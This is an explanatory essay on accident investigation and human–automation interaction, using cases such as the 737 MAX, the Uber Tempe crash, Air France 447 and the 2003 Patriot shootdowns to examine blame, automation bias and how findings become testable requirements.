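In 2003 the fishing boat Taki-Tooo capsized while crossing a sandbar in Oregon, killing the captain and ten passengers. Although there were no recordings, the NTSB could say much more about the captain's decision to cross. He had worked in the area for over 26 years. He had checked the forecast the night before and again that morning, and he waited at the bar for about half an hour while other boats crossed. The last boat to cross before his was the same length and had a slightly weaker engine, and he had once owned it. His passengers had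 asked for him by name, and he would have had to disappoint them in person if he turned back. The investigators ruled out fatigue and illness, and found no sign that he had crossed for the money.

This account is plausible, but the captain was dead, so nobody could check it with him. The investigators qualified it with "probably" and "possibly", and they still named his decision to cross as the probable cause. Local rationality helps explain why someone made a decision, but a decision can make sense to the person making it and still be a bad one.

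### Would someone else have done the same?

The usual way to check whether replacing the operator would help is the *substitution test*, which the aviation researcher Neil Johnston proposed in the 1990s. The investigator imagines a different person in the operator's place, with the same training and motivation and only the information the operator had. If that person would probably have done the same thing, dismissing the operator will not prevent the next accident. James Reason suggested asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

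The colleagues usually know about the accident, so hindsight affects them too, and they may want to protect a friend. It is better to put them in a simulator without telling them why, or to look at what other people did in similar cases. A bad habit that everyone shares will pass the test, which shows the individual is not the problem but doesn't make the habit safe.

The test can mislead a designer in the opposite direction. Suppose 19 out of 20 pilots would handle a fault correctly. The one who fails did worse than almost all their colleagues, and a disciplinary panel might reasonably blame them. But if the fault occurs on 40 flights, the designer should expect two pilots to fail. Replacing pilots after each crash would do little to prevent these failures, because nobody knows in advance which pilots will fail.

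### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it altogether, they had to flip two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

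Three crews met this software with a faulty sensor. The first two flew the same aircraft on consecutive days.

| Flight | What the crew did about the stabiliser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Reversed several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Reversed more than 20 movements, but not the last few completely | 189 people died |
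| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Reversed one movement partly and one fully, then used the cutout switches, but apparently restored power later | 157 people died |

After the first crash, the retired NTSB investigator Roger Cox told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one Lion Air crew had coped and the next had not. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, shows that the earlier crew had unusual help, which makes their flight a weaker substitution test than it first appears. An off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX was in the cockpit and warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain had also discussed the replacement of the sensor with an engineer before take-off. Even so, he did not use the cutout switches until more than two minutes after making an urgency call. A few minutes later he turned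 the power back on, and the stabiliser began moving again almost immediately.

Boeing had expected pilots to respond much faster. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

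Boeing's simulator tests were also easier than the real event, because its engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots saw a wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. The crews on the three flights had all this plus a "stick shaker", which vibrates the column loudly to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Based on its assumptions, Boeing had rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

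According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. That procedure worked on the first of the three flights, but the Indonesian findings that AirInsight published include two reasons why a competent crew might not think of it. Pilots moving to the MAX had not practised it again during transition training, and nothing in the cockpit immediately connected what they were seeing with the procedure.

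The pilots' performance still mattered. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also named a lack of proper pilot training as a major contributor. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. So although the evidence against Boeing's assumptions is strong, it does not show that both crews did everything that could be expected of them.

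Events after the first crash came close to testing whether correcting the operator would prevent a recurrence. Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew did use them, but the nose was already trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder picked up signs that trim power was on again, contrary to the new instructions, and MCAS then acted once more. The instructions had not been enough to prevent a second crash, even if restoring the power counts as a further pilot error. Boeing's redesign, described in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, required two sensors to agree before MCAS could act and limited it to one activation,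 which pilots could overpower with the control column.

The surviving captain's flight is relevant to outcome bias. After regaining control, he continued to Jakarta, and the stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes in total. Boeing's records of 27 such events on 737s between 2001 and 2018 show that 21 crews turned back or diverted and five continued, including his. The records don't show what the remaining crew did. KNKT called his decision to continue highly unusual, though none of the three checklists he used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport.

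He also reported the speed and altitude warnings to the engineers but left out the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser and his use of the cutout switches. KNKT attributed the gaps to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were related. Every account of pilot error would probably have included these choices if he had crashed, but because he landed, most people remember his flight as the one that was handled correctly.

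### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver in the front seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken more braking than the design allowed. Uber's engineers had relied on the driver to handle such emergencies. They had also deactivated the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

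The driver was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 60 metres to stop on a dry road, a distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. This fits the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She knew that watching the road was her job, so she had a better option and could reasonably have taken it.

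A different driver might not have solved the problem. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Many drivers would have kept their phones out of sight, but their attention would still have wandered on the same loop, night after night. Uber had few ways to notice this. After the crash, it made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, which helps whether or not the driver is looking.

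The Board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road (Insurance Journal, 2019). It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In the McCain case, also decided in 2019, it instead put the organisation's failings first. It is hard to see a consistent rule behind the two decisions. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, seemed more concerned with the organisation than the wording of the Tempe finding suggests. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes him calling the actions of both the driver and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem".

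Arizona prosecuted only the driver. In 2019 a prosecutor there found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's findings about Uber, because a criminal court has to decide whether the driver's conduct contributed to the accident and fell below what the law requires. It doesn't have to decide whether the next driver would do the same, which is the most important question for safety.

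People in this position can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Tempe fits the term only in part. The driver's brakes and steering worked, and she had chosen to look away, so some of the blame was hers. But Uber had removed other protections and then relied on her attention, and only she faced criminal charges. The MAX pilots are a better example, since Boeing's defence relied on them doing something within seconds that its own tests had never examined under realistic conditions. People using decision aids can also be in this position without being distracted, for instance through automation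 bias. The dispute over who is to blame for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises the same worry.

### Are most accidents due to human error?

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that the label "human error" tends to hide the underlying causes of accidents. They also repeat the common estimate that human failure is responsible for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, and cite the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) figure of 94% for road crashes. Such statistics often make operator error seem like the explanation before an accident has been investigated.

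The 94% comes from a survey of about 5,500 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, NHTSA's researchers recorded a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the last critical event before the collision. This was often the final failure in a chain, and NHTSA warned against treating it as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. A crash in which a driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend counts towards the 94%, even if the poor lighting contributed. In Tempe, a researcher using this method could have recorded the driver's inattention but not that Uber had switched off the emergency braking.

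A percentage like this can also mislead because an accident can have several necessary conditions, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. Attributing 94% of crashes to drivers therefore does not leave only 6% for everything else. An engineer could go through the same crashes, ask how many a better road or car would have prevented, and also arrive at a large number, so the two figures could easily add up to more than 100%. Nor is the 94% an estimate of how many crashes self-driving cars might prevent, though their makers have quoted it that way, because these cars could still fail in ways that human drivers do not.

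Such counts also omit the accidents that people prevent. Lion Air 043 does not appear in any table of accidents, because three pilots prevented one. Finding out whether people make a system more or less safe requires knowing how often they prevent accidents as well as how often they fail, and companies rarely record the successes.

### When blame is fair

Some operators are reckless, and a few mean to do harm. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and 149 others. A comparable pilot would not have done the same, but there was still something to learn about the system. The reinforced door that kept the captain out was designed to stop hijackers, and European regulators responded to the crash by recommending that two people always remain in the cockpit.

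Victims and their families are also owed more than safety recommendations. They may want someone to admit what happened, pay for the harm and face punishment if the law calls for it. A safety investigation cannot provide this.

Blaming "the system" can also become an excuse. If an accident has nine contributing factors and each belongs to a different department, each department can blame the other eight. Only one person stood trial in the United States over the 737 MAX, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Many relatives of the dead did not consider this accountability. A system consists largely of decisions that people made, such as Boeing's choice to let one sensor trigger MCAS. The US Air Force has a sensible safeguard against this excuse, a rule that investigators should look beyond a faulty object to whoever was responsible for it.

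*Just culture* is the most widely accepted attempt at a settlement. It aims mainly to get people to report mistakes, which they won't do if they expect punishment for every one. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. In a version popular in hospitals, which the American engineer and lawyer David Marx set out in 2001, managers support someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who consciously ignored a serious risk.

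The nurse who confirmed the pump's default within two seconds shows how hard these categories are to apply. One manager might call it a slip and another a risky habit. A third, who has just met the patient's family, might say the nurse must have ignored an obvious danger to miss such a label. Hindsight bias pushes all of them towards the harshest answer. For this reason the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line matters more than where an organisation draws it. A panel of nurses who don't know what happened to the patient would be fairer than one manager who does, though hospitals would struggle to arrange this after a widely discussed death.

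An employer also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 a jury in Tennessee convicted a former nurse of criminally negligent homicide after she took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. She had overridden the cabinet's normal checks, which her lawyer said was routine at the hospital. She had admitted the mistake at once. The prosecutors had an arguable case, since she had missed several warnings. But other nurses could reasonably conclude that admitting a mistake quickly might later help convict them.

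Just culture would not have filled the gaps in the Lion Air captain's report either. There is no sign that he was afraid to report. He filed a safety report within hours and tried to reach his duty manager, but he did not understand which of the aircraft's symptoms mattered.

Employers mostly apply these ideas to people at the scene, but they could ask the same questions about designers and managers. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking so that it and Uber's own driving system would not interfere with each other. One could still ask whether the engineers who approved this knew what they were giving up, and whether comparable engineers at another company would have approved it too.

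## How does automation lead competent people into error?

If most competent people would make the same mistake with the same machine, an investigator has to find out how the machine contributed to it. Psychologists have studied this problem since around 1980 and have described several mechanisms. People misunderstand what the automation is doing, lose the skills they need to take over from it, lose track of events while it is in control, or accept its output instead of looking for themselves. Most of these mechanisms probably played some part in the loss of Air France flight 447.

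### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls and loses lift when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years but were still readable, so *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, times events to the second.

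The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The two copilots had roughly 6,500 and 2,900 flying hours, and the less experienced one was flying.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the speed probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
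| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again, after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues. The copilot applies maximum thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops, after 54 seconds |
| about 2:12:17 | The copilot pushes the nose down. The speeds become valid and the warning sounds again |
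| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The warning stopped because the software, which calculated the risk of a stall from the angle of attack, ignored that angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. An airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly. This one was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and the air met the probes at such an angle that the measured speed dropped below the limit. The warning went silent when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot correctly began to lower the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

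Flying's *The final chapter* reports that the investigators recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. The warning's fault at those speeds helps explain why nobody later diagnosed the stall, including the captain, who entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped. It cannot explain how the aircraft came to stall, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it.

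The BEA summarised the accident as six successive events, five of which were things the crew did wrong or failed to do. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the failure did not make a crash inevitable. Research on automation helps explain why these pilots, who were qualified and had passed their checks, responded as they did.

### Modes and surprises

An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its user did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Many surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how a system responds to the same command. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The captain of the John S. McCain had a related problem when he chose backup manual mode without knowing that it removed a safeguard.

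The best-known studies are by Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of their work for NASA. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that they still did not understand some of its modes and features.

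One crew reported that they had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet in the flight computer, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000. They did not correct the entry. Hours of flying can pass before such an omission matters. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they had started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. In another 28 reports, modes had changed without a command from the pilot, for example because the aircraft had reached a target height or was getting too slow.

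Only 15% of the pilots replied to the questionnaire, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Most handled the routine tasks well, but the unusual ones went badly.

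Just before take-off, each of 20 pilots had to explain how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, this throttle drives the engines to take-off thrust, and if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it first, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the throttle. Of the four who included it, one did not know why it was necessary.

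Later in the flight, the experimenters switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbol and guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. People are much worse at noticing when something disappears than when something new appears, so removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a failure.

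The take-off result is striking, but the pilots were describing the procedure rather than carrying it out. In a real aircraft, they would have felt the levers move under their hands. It is more worrying that many were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots could do their job with a handful of familiar modes, so ordinary flights gave them few chances to discover these gaps. A survey of satisfied users can miss such problems for the same reason.

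On Air France 447, the loss of airspeed readings switched the flight controls from "normal law", in which computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", in which they do not. The other copilot announced the change correctly, but nothing in the crew's response suggests that either copilot thought through what it meant. The "flight director", a true decision aid, added to the confusion. Its two bars show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings were lost, then came back several times, and for part of that time they indicated nose up. The investigators thought the bars might have encouraged the copilot to keep pulling back on the stick.

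### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can worsen the problems its designers hoped to remove. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave reasons why people do both badly.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a chemical plant with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of watching a machine control the plant, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong.

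The flying copilot on Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Long-haul crews fly mostly on autopilot, so he had probably flown by hand for very little of that time. The BEA found that neither copilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable speeds at high altitude, although both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speeds. In the first seconds after taking over, the flying copilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop as he tried to level the wings. This is close to the overcorrection that Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier, although the change of flight law had also made the aircraft more sensitive in roll.

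Automation can also leave people watching displays on which very little happens. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively to such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

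Her argument about checking decisions is the most relevant to modern aids. If a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. But if the organisation bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgment should settle which answers are acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She suggested making the computer use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

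*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by examples, mostly from process industries, not an experiment. It has held up well, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates its central point, that an unskilled person cannot supervise automation because they would not know what to look for. Operators also get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the best systems may need the most spending on training, even though many organisations buy automation hoping to spend less.

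### Losing track of the situation

Even a skilled person needs to know what is going on before they can act. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine does not have time to do this.

Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task in which routes had to be chosen. Some participants decided everything themselves, some received recommendations from an expert system (a program that applies rules from human experts), and others watched while the system decided. Then the system failed and the participants had to continue alone.

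Participants who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. This loss of awareness was worst under full automation and smaller when participants still made part of the decision themselves. They could still report the basic facts, and the loss was mainly in their understanding of the situation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, because people remember and understand more of what they work out themselves than of what they watch. The task was far simpler than flying an aircraft, and the participants did not have years of experience to draw on.

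This finding matters to designers because an operator who can see all the data may still not have thought about it, so better displays may not be enough. On Air France 447, valid speeds were back on the left-hand display within half a minute. By then the aircraft was climbing, slowing and setting off alarms, and the crew had to work out from scratch what had happened to it.

### Accepting the aid's output

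*Automation bias* is relying on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to *omission errors*, in which the user misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which the user follows the aid's wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid on the same simulated flight task. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups. One group had only the instruments, while the other also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The second group knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

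When the computer failed to report an event, its users missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without a computer missed the same events about 3% of the time. When the computer gave advice that the instruments contradicted, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time.

Almost everyone in the comparison group, working without an aid, caught the events on the instruments, so carelessness alone does not explain the omissions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, concludes that the omissions came from having an aid and not from a general tendency towards complacency. It also reports that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. The unaided students did better overall, but the experiment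 included many more failures than a good aid would produce, so this result should not be generalized to all aids.

Mosier, Skitka and other colleagues found that airline pilots in a simulator made errors similar to those of students. The pilots missed roughly half of the events that the automation had failed to handle. They also shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument supported. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. An investigator who interviewed these pilots would have heard honest but false accounts of evidence confirming the warning.

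Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that an employer can make pilots feel responsible by instructing them to.

*Complacency*, the NTSB's explanation for the distracted driver in Tempe, is closely related. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two manual tasks while automation monitored engine gauges for faults. Volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose automation kept changing in reliability caught about 82%. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults. Complacency therefore seems to be partly a way of dividing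 limited attention. It is reasonable for someone with three tasks to check least often the one that automation seems to be handling well.

A wrong aid also tends to do more damage than a missing one, since people who can see that their aid has failed at least know to start looking for the problem themselves. In experiments on diagnosing faults, people lost some speed and a little accuracy when their aid stopped working, but far more accuracy when it gave the wrong diagnosis.

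### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation weakens skill, awareness and checking, then adding more of it should improve routine performance but do more harm when it fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved, but people had less situation awareness and performed worse after a failure. Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The harmful effects were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, as a decision aid does when it starts to make recommendations.

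Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold in real workplaces, since most of the evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks. They studied trained operators working through realistic scenarios in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off, in which more automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

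Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was not a proper test. Their objection has some force, because the theory links worse performance in a failure to the help that automation gives in normal conditions. If the extra automation made little difference to operators' normal work, one would not expect it to make much difference in a failure either. Studies with professional operators also tend to be small, because these operators are scarce and expensive, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

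Jamieson and Skraaning are still right to be cautious about applying the laboratory results to real work. Years of training, observant colleagues, and many other sources of information might each protect a control-room crew when the aid is wrong. The 18 experiments are good evidence that the trade-off can happen, but they do not establish its size in a particular hospital or command post. Before adding a recommendation to a display that previously only sorted information, a designer should test how people who do the job perform when the recommendation is wrong.

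### Who trusts too much?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how automation bias varies with people's knowledge of AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in a national-security scenario. Some received advice from an AI system, some received advice from a human analyst and some received none. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how well tested they said the adviser was. They looked at whether people changed their answers after seeing the advice.

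Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers and analysts, a half-day introduction to an AI system could make its users trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and their knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so those who knew a lot may have differed from the others in many other ways.

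Recent work on AI has qualified earlier findings without overturning them. In *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published since 2015 and found that over-reliance also depended on professional expertise, knowledge of AI, and the effort needed to verify an answer. Explanations from the AI often made it more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, and complicated explanations could increase misplaced trust.

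In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) considers engineers who use AI to list hazards. An engineer who starts from the AI's list may spend most of the available time checking its entries, and may doubt any further hazard because the AI did not list it. Managers who see a first draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. Siddique assumes in a mathematical model that engineers would spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking, but this figure was not measured. Even if every entry is correct, the list could do harm by stopping people from thinking of hazards it omits.

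### What is a human check worth?

Organisations often defend an AI aid by saying that a human checks every output, but this can leave unclear how many errors get through. Suppose an aid sorts cases into safe and dangerous, and wrongly passes 10% of the dangerous ones as safe. A person working without the aid misses 20%.

If the person and the aid make their mistakes independently, the person will miss 20% of the cases the aid has missed. The share that gets past both is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%. People usually have this calculation in mind when they call a human check a second layer of defence.

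But the person sees that the aid has passed a case before looking at it. If people who trust the aid miss 70% of the dangerous cases it has passed, the share of dangerous cases that escapes is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, or 7%. In general, this share is the aid's miss rate multiplied by the person's miss rate *on the cases the aid missed*, not by their ordinary miss rate.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases that escape, out of 1,000 |
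|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 |
| Aid alone | 100 |
| Aid, then a person whose errors are independent | 20 |
| Aid, then a person who trusts it | 70 |

The trusting person still helps, reducing the aid's misses from 100 to 70. But the organisation expected the check to catch 80 of those misses, not 30. These figures also assume that the person accepts every correct warning. If they wrongly dismiss just 5% of the 900 dangerous cases that the aid flags, another 45 are missed. The total is then 115, which is more than the 100 that the aid would miss with nobody checking it.

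The 70% is made up, but a large gap is realistic. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people missed events about fourteen times as often when an aid had failed to report them, compared with three and a half times in this example. Errors can also coincide when trust plays no part. A blurred X-ray is hard to read for both a radiologist and a computer. Air France 447 had several speed probes so that one could fail safely, but ice probably blocked them together.

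One remedy is to have the person judge the case before seeing the aid's answer. Siddique recommends this kind of arrangement for hazard analysis, where engineers have weeks. An operator with seconds per case cannot do this every time, but an organisation could have operators do it for a random sample of cases to learn how far their judgments and the aid's depend on each other.

Without such a sample, testers learn very little from ordinary use. If one case in 100 is dangerous, then 10,000 cases include about 100 dangerous ones, and the aid misses about ten of them. Only those ten cases would test the human check. A person whose errors were independent of the aid's would miss two of them and a person who trusted the aid would miss seven, but chance could hide much of that difference. Testers can get a better answer by adding known dangerous cases that the aid passes as safe, without telling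 the users which ones they are.

Time pressure has the same effect even on people who do not trust the aid. Suppose an operator examines cases as carefully as someone working alone, but has time for only one in four and has to accept the aid's answer for the rest. Of the 100 dangerous cases the aid missed, the operator examines 25 and catches 20. The other 80 go undetected, which is more than the trusting person misses.

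## How does a finding become a requirement that can be tested?

An investigator who finds out how an aid misled its users still has to turn that finding into a requirement that an engineer can build to and a tester can check. The US Army faced this task when its Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army's first attempt at a fix helped to cause the second shootdown.

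### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence missile system is a decision aid in semi-automatic mode, because it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among aircraft, where targets are easier to misidentify.

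On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide what to do. The battery shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

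After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters who oversaw several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted the batteries to prepare, but their software was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

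An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. Hawley isn't a neutral judge, since he had warned of trouble with automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but his explanation of the mechanism does not depend on his opinion of the reprimand.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged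 nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board also judged the missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine engagements successful. It warned in its public summary that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

### From finding to test

The loss of the F-18 shows how to get from a finding to a test in seven steps.

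1. *Finding.* The investigator states what happened and gives the evidence. A launcher fired after the tactical director ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready.
2. *Causal mechanism.* The investigator explains how one event led to the next, in enough detail for an engineer to see where to interrupt the sequence. The software had already classified the false track as a missile, and only the launchers' standby status was holding it back. Ending standby therefore amounted to an order to fire. A team that skipped this step might conclude that the director gave a bad order and recommend a better director.
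3. *Hazard.* The analyst restates the mechanism as a state of the system, without the people or the date. The battery is in automatic mode, and a target that nobody has checked is waiting for a launcher. This description also covers cases that have not happened, such as a launcher that becomes ready after a repair while the software is wrong about an airliner.
4. *Safety constraint.* The analyst states what the system must never do, and leaves the means open. Making a launcher ready must never cause a launch by itself.
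5. *Requirement.* The engineer adds the conditions and a threshold: *In every operating mode, when a launcher changes from standby to ready, the system must not fire at any track until an operator has authorised fire at that particular track. It must not break this rule once in 3,000 simulated changes.*
6. *Test.* Testers put a false missile track into a simulator, make a launcher ready and see whether the system fires. They vary the mode, the number of tracks and the moment at which the order arrives.
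7. *Record.* An entry links the result and the software version back through every step to the finding.

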